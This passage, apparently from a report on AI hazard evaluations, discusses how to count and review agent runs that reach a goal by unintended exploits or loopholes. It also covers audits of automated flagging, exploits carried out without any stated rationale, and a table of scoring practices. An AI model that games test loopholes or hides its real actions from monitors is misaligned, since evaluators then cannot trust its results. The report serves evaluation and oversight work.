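Suppose these labels apply to 30, 12, 8 and 50 of 100 runs, respectively. The raw pass rate is 50%, but the model used the assigned flaw in 30% of runs and caused the harm in 42%. Testers can publish all these figures and note which of the 12 unintended routes also exist in real systems. A reader interested in a particular skill can then use the 30% figure, and a regulator worried about harm can use the 42%.

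Separate counts also limit the damage when a reviewer makes a mistake. If a rule scores unintended successes as failures, a reviewer who mistakes an intended attack for an unintended one removes it from the score. With labels, the same mistake only moves the run from one count of real attacks to another. Testers can also relabel old runs when they learn something new. SWE-bench's public repository keeps the logs behind its leaderboard, so outsiders could work out how much a newly discovered loophole had affected earlier results.

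Reviewers can be accurate, as the audit of ExploitGym's judges showed, but small audits can't rule out many missed cases. Thaman used fixed rules to search logs of agents' actions, then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flags were wrong, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But even if 5.8% of all unflagged runs contained exploits, a sample of 50 would include none about one time in 20. Since about 93.5% of runs in the ordinary version had no flag, the rules would then have missed exploits in roughly 5% of all runs, almost as many as they found.

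Reviewers also need to look at what an agent did, not only at what it wrote about its plans. Among models that exposed their reasoning, 28% of the exploits had no stated rationale. Reading long records of actions takes more time and computing power, and CAISI's approach multiplies both by using three reviewers and then people. Testers who can't do this for every run can review all the passes and a random sample of the failures, since a failed run may contain a real attack that the grader did not recognise.

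| Practice | Effect on a hazard score | What it can wrongly delete | When to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input test | Lowers it if testers delete the questions it flags | Questions that models answer from real knowledge | As a warning, with both scores reported |
| Adversarial filtering | Lowers it by construction | Abilities that strong models already have | For training data and for finding weaknesses |
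| Repair and rerun | Raises or lowers it, depending on how testers scored the first run | Routes that real systems also have | For any suspicious pass, alongside the first result |
| Hardening | Usually lowers it | Real flaws and partial attacks | For openings that exist only in the test |
| Rules about the route | Lower it for models that obey | Attacks that an attacker would request | For measuring one specified skill |
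| Blocking the internet | Usually lowers it | Help that attackers can look up | For safety, with stored sources where they matter |
| Transcript review | Lowers it if unintended passes become failures; leaves the total unchanged if testers only label them | Real attacks that a reviewer mislabels | Always, with separate counts |
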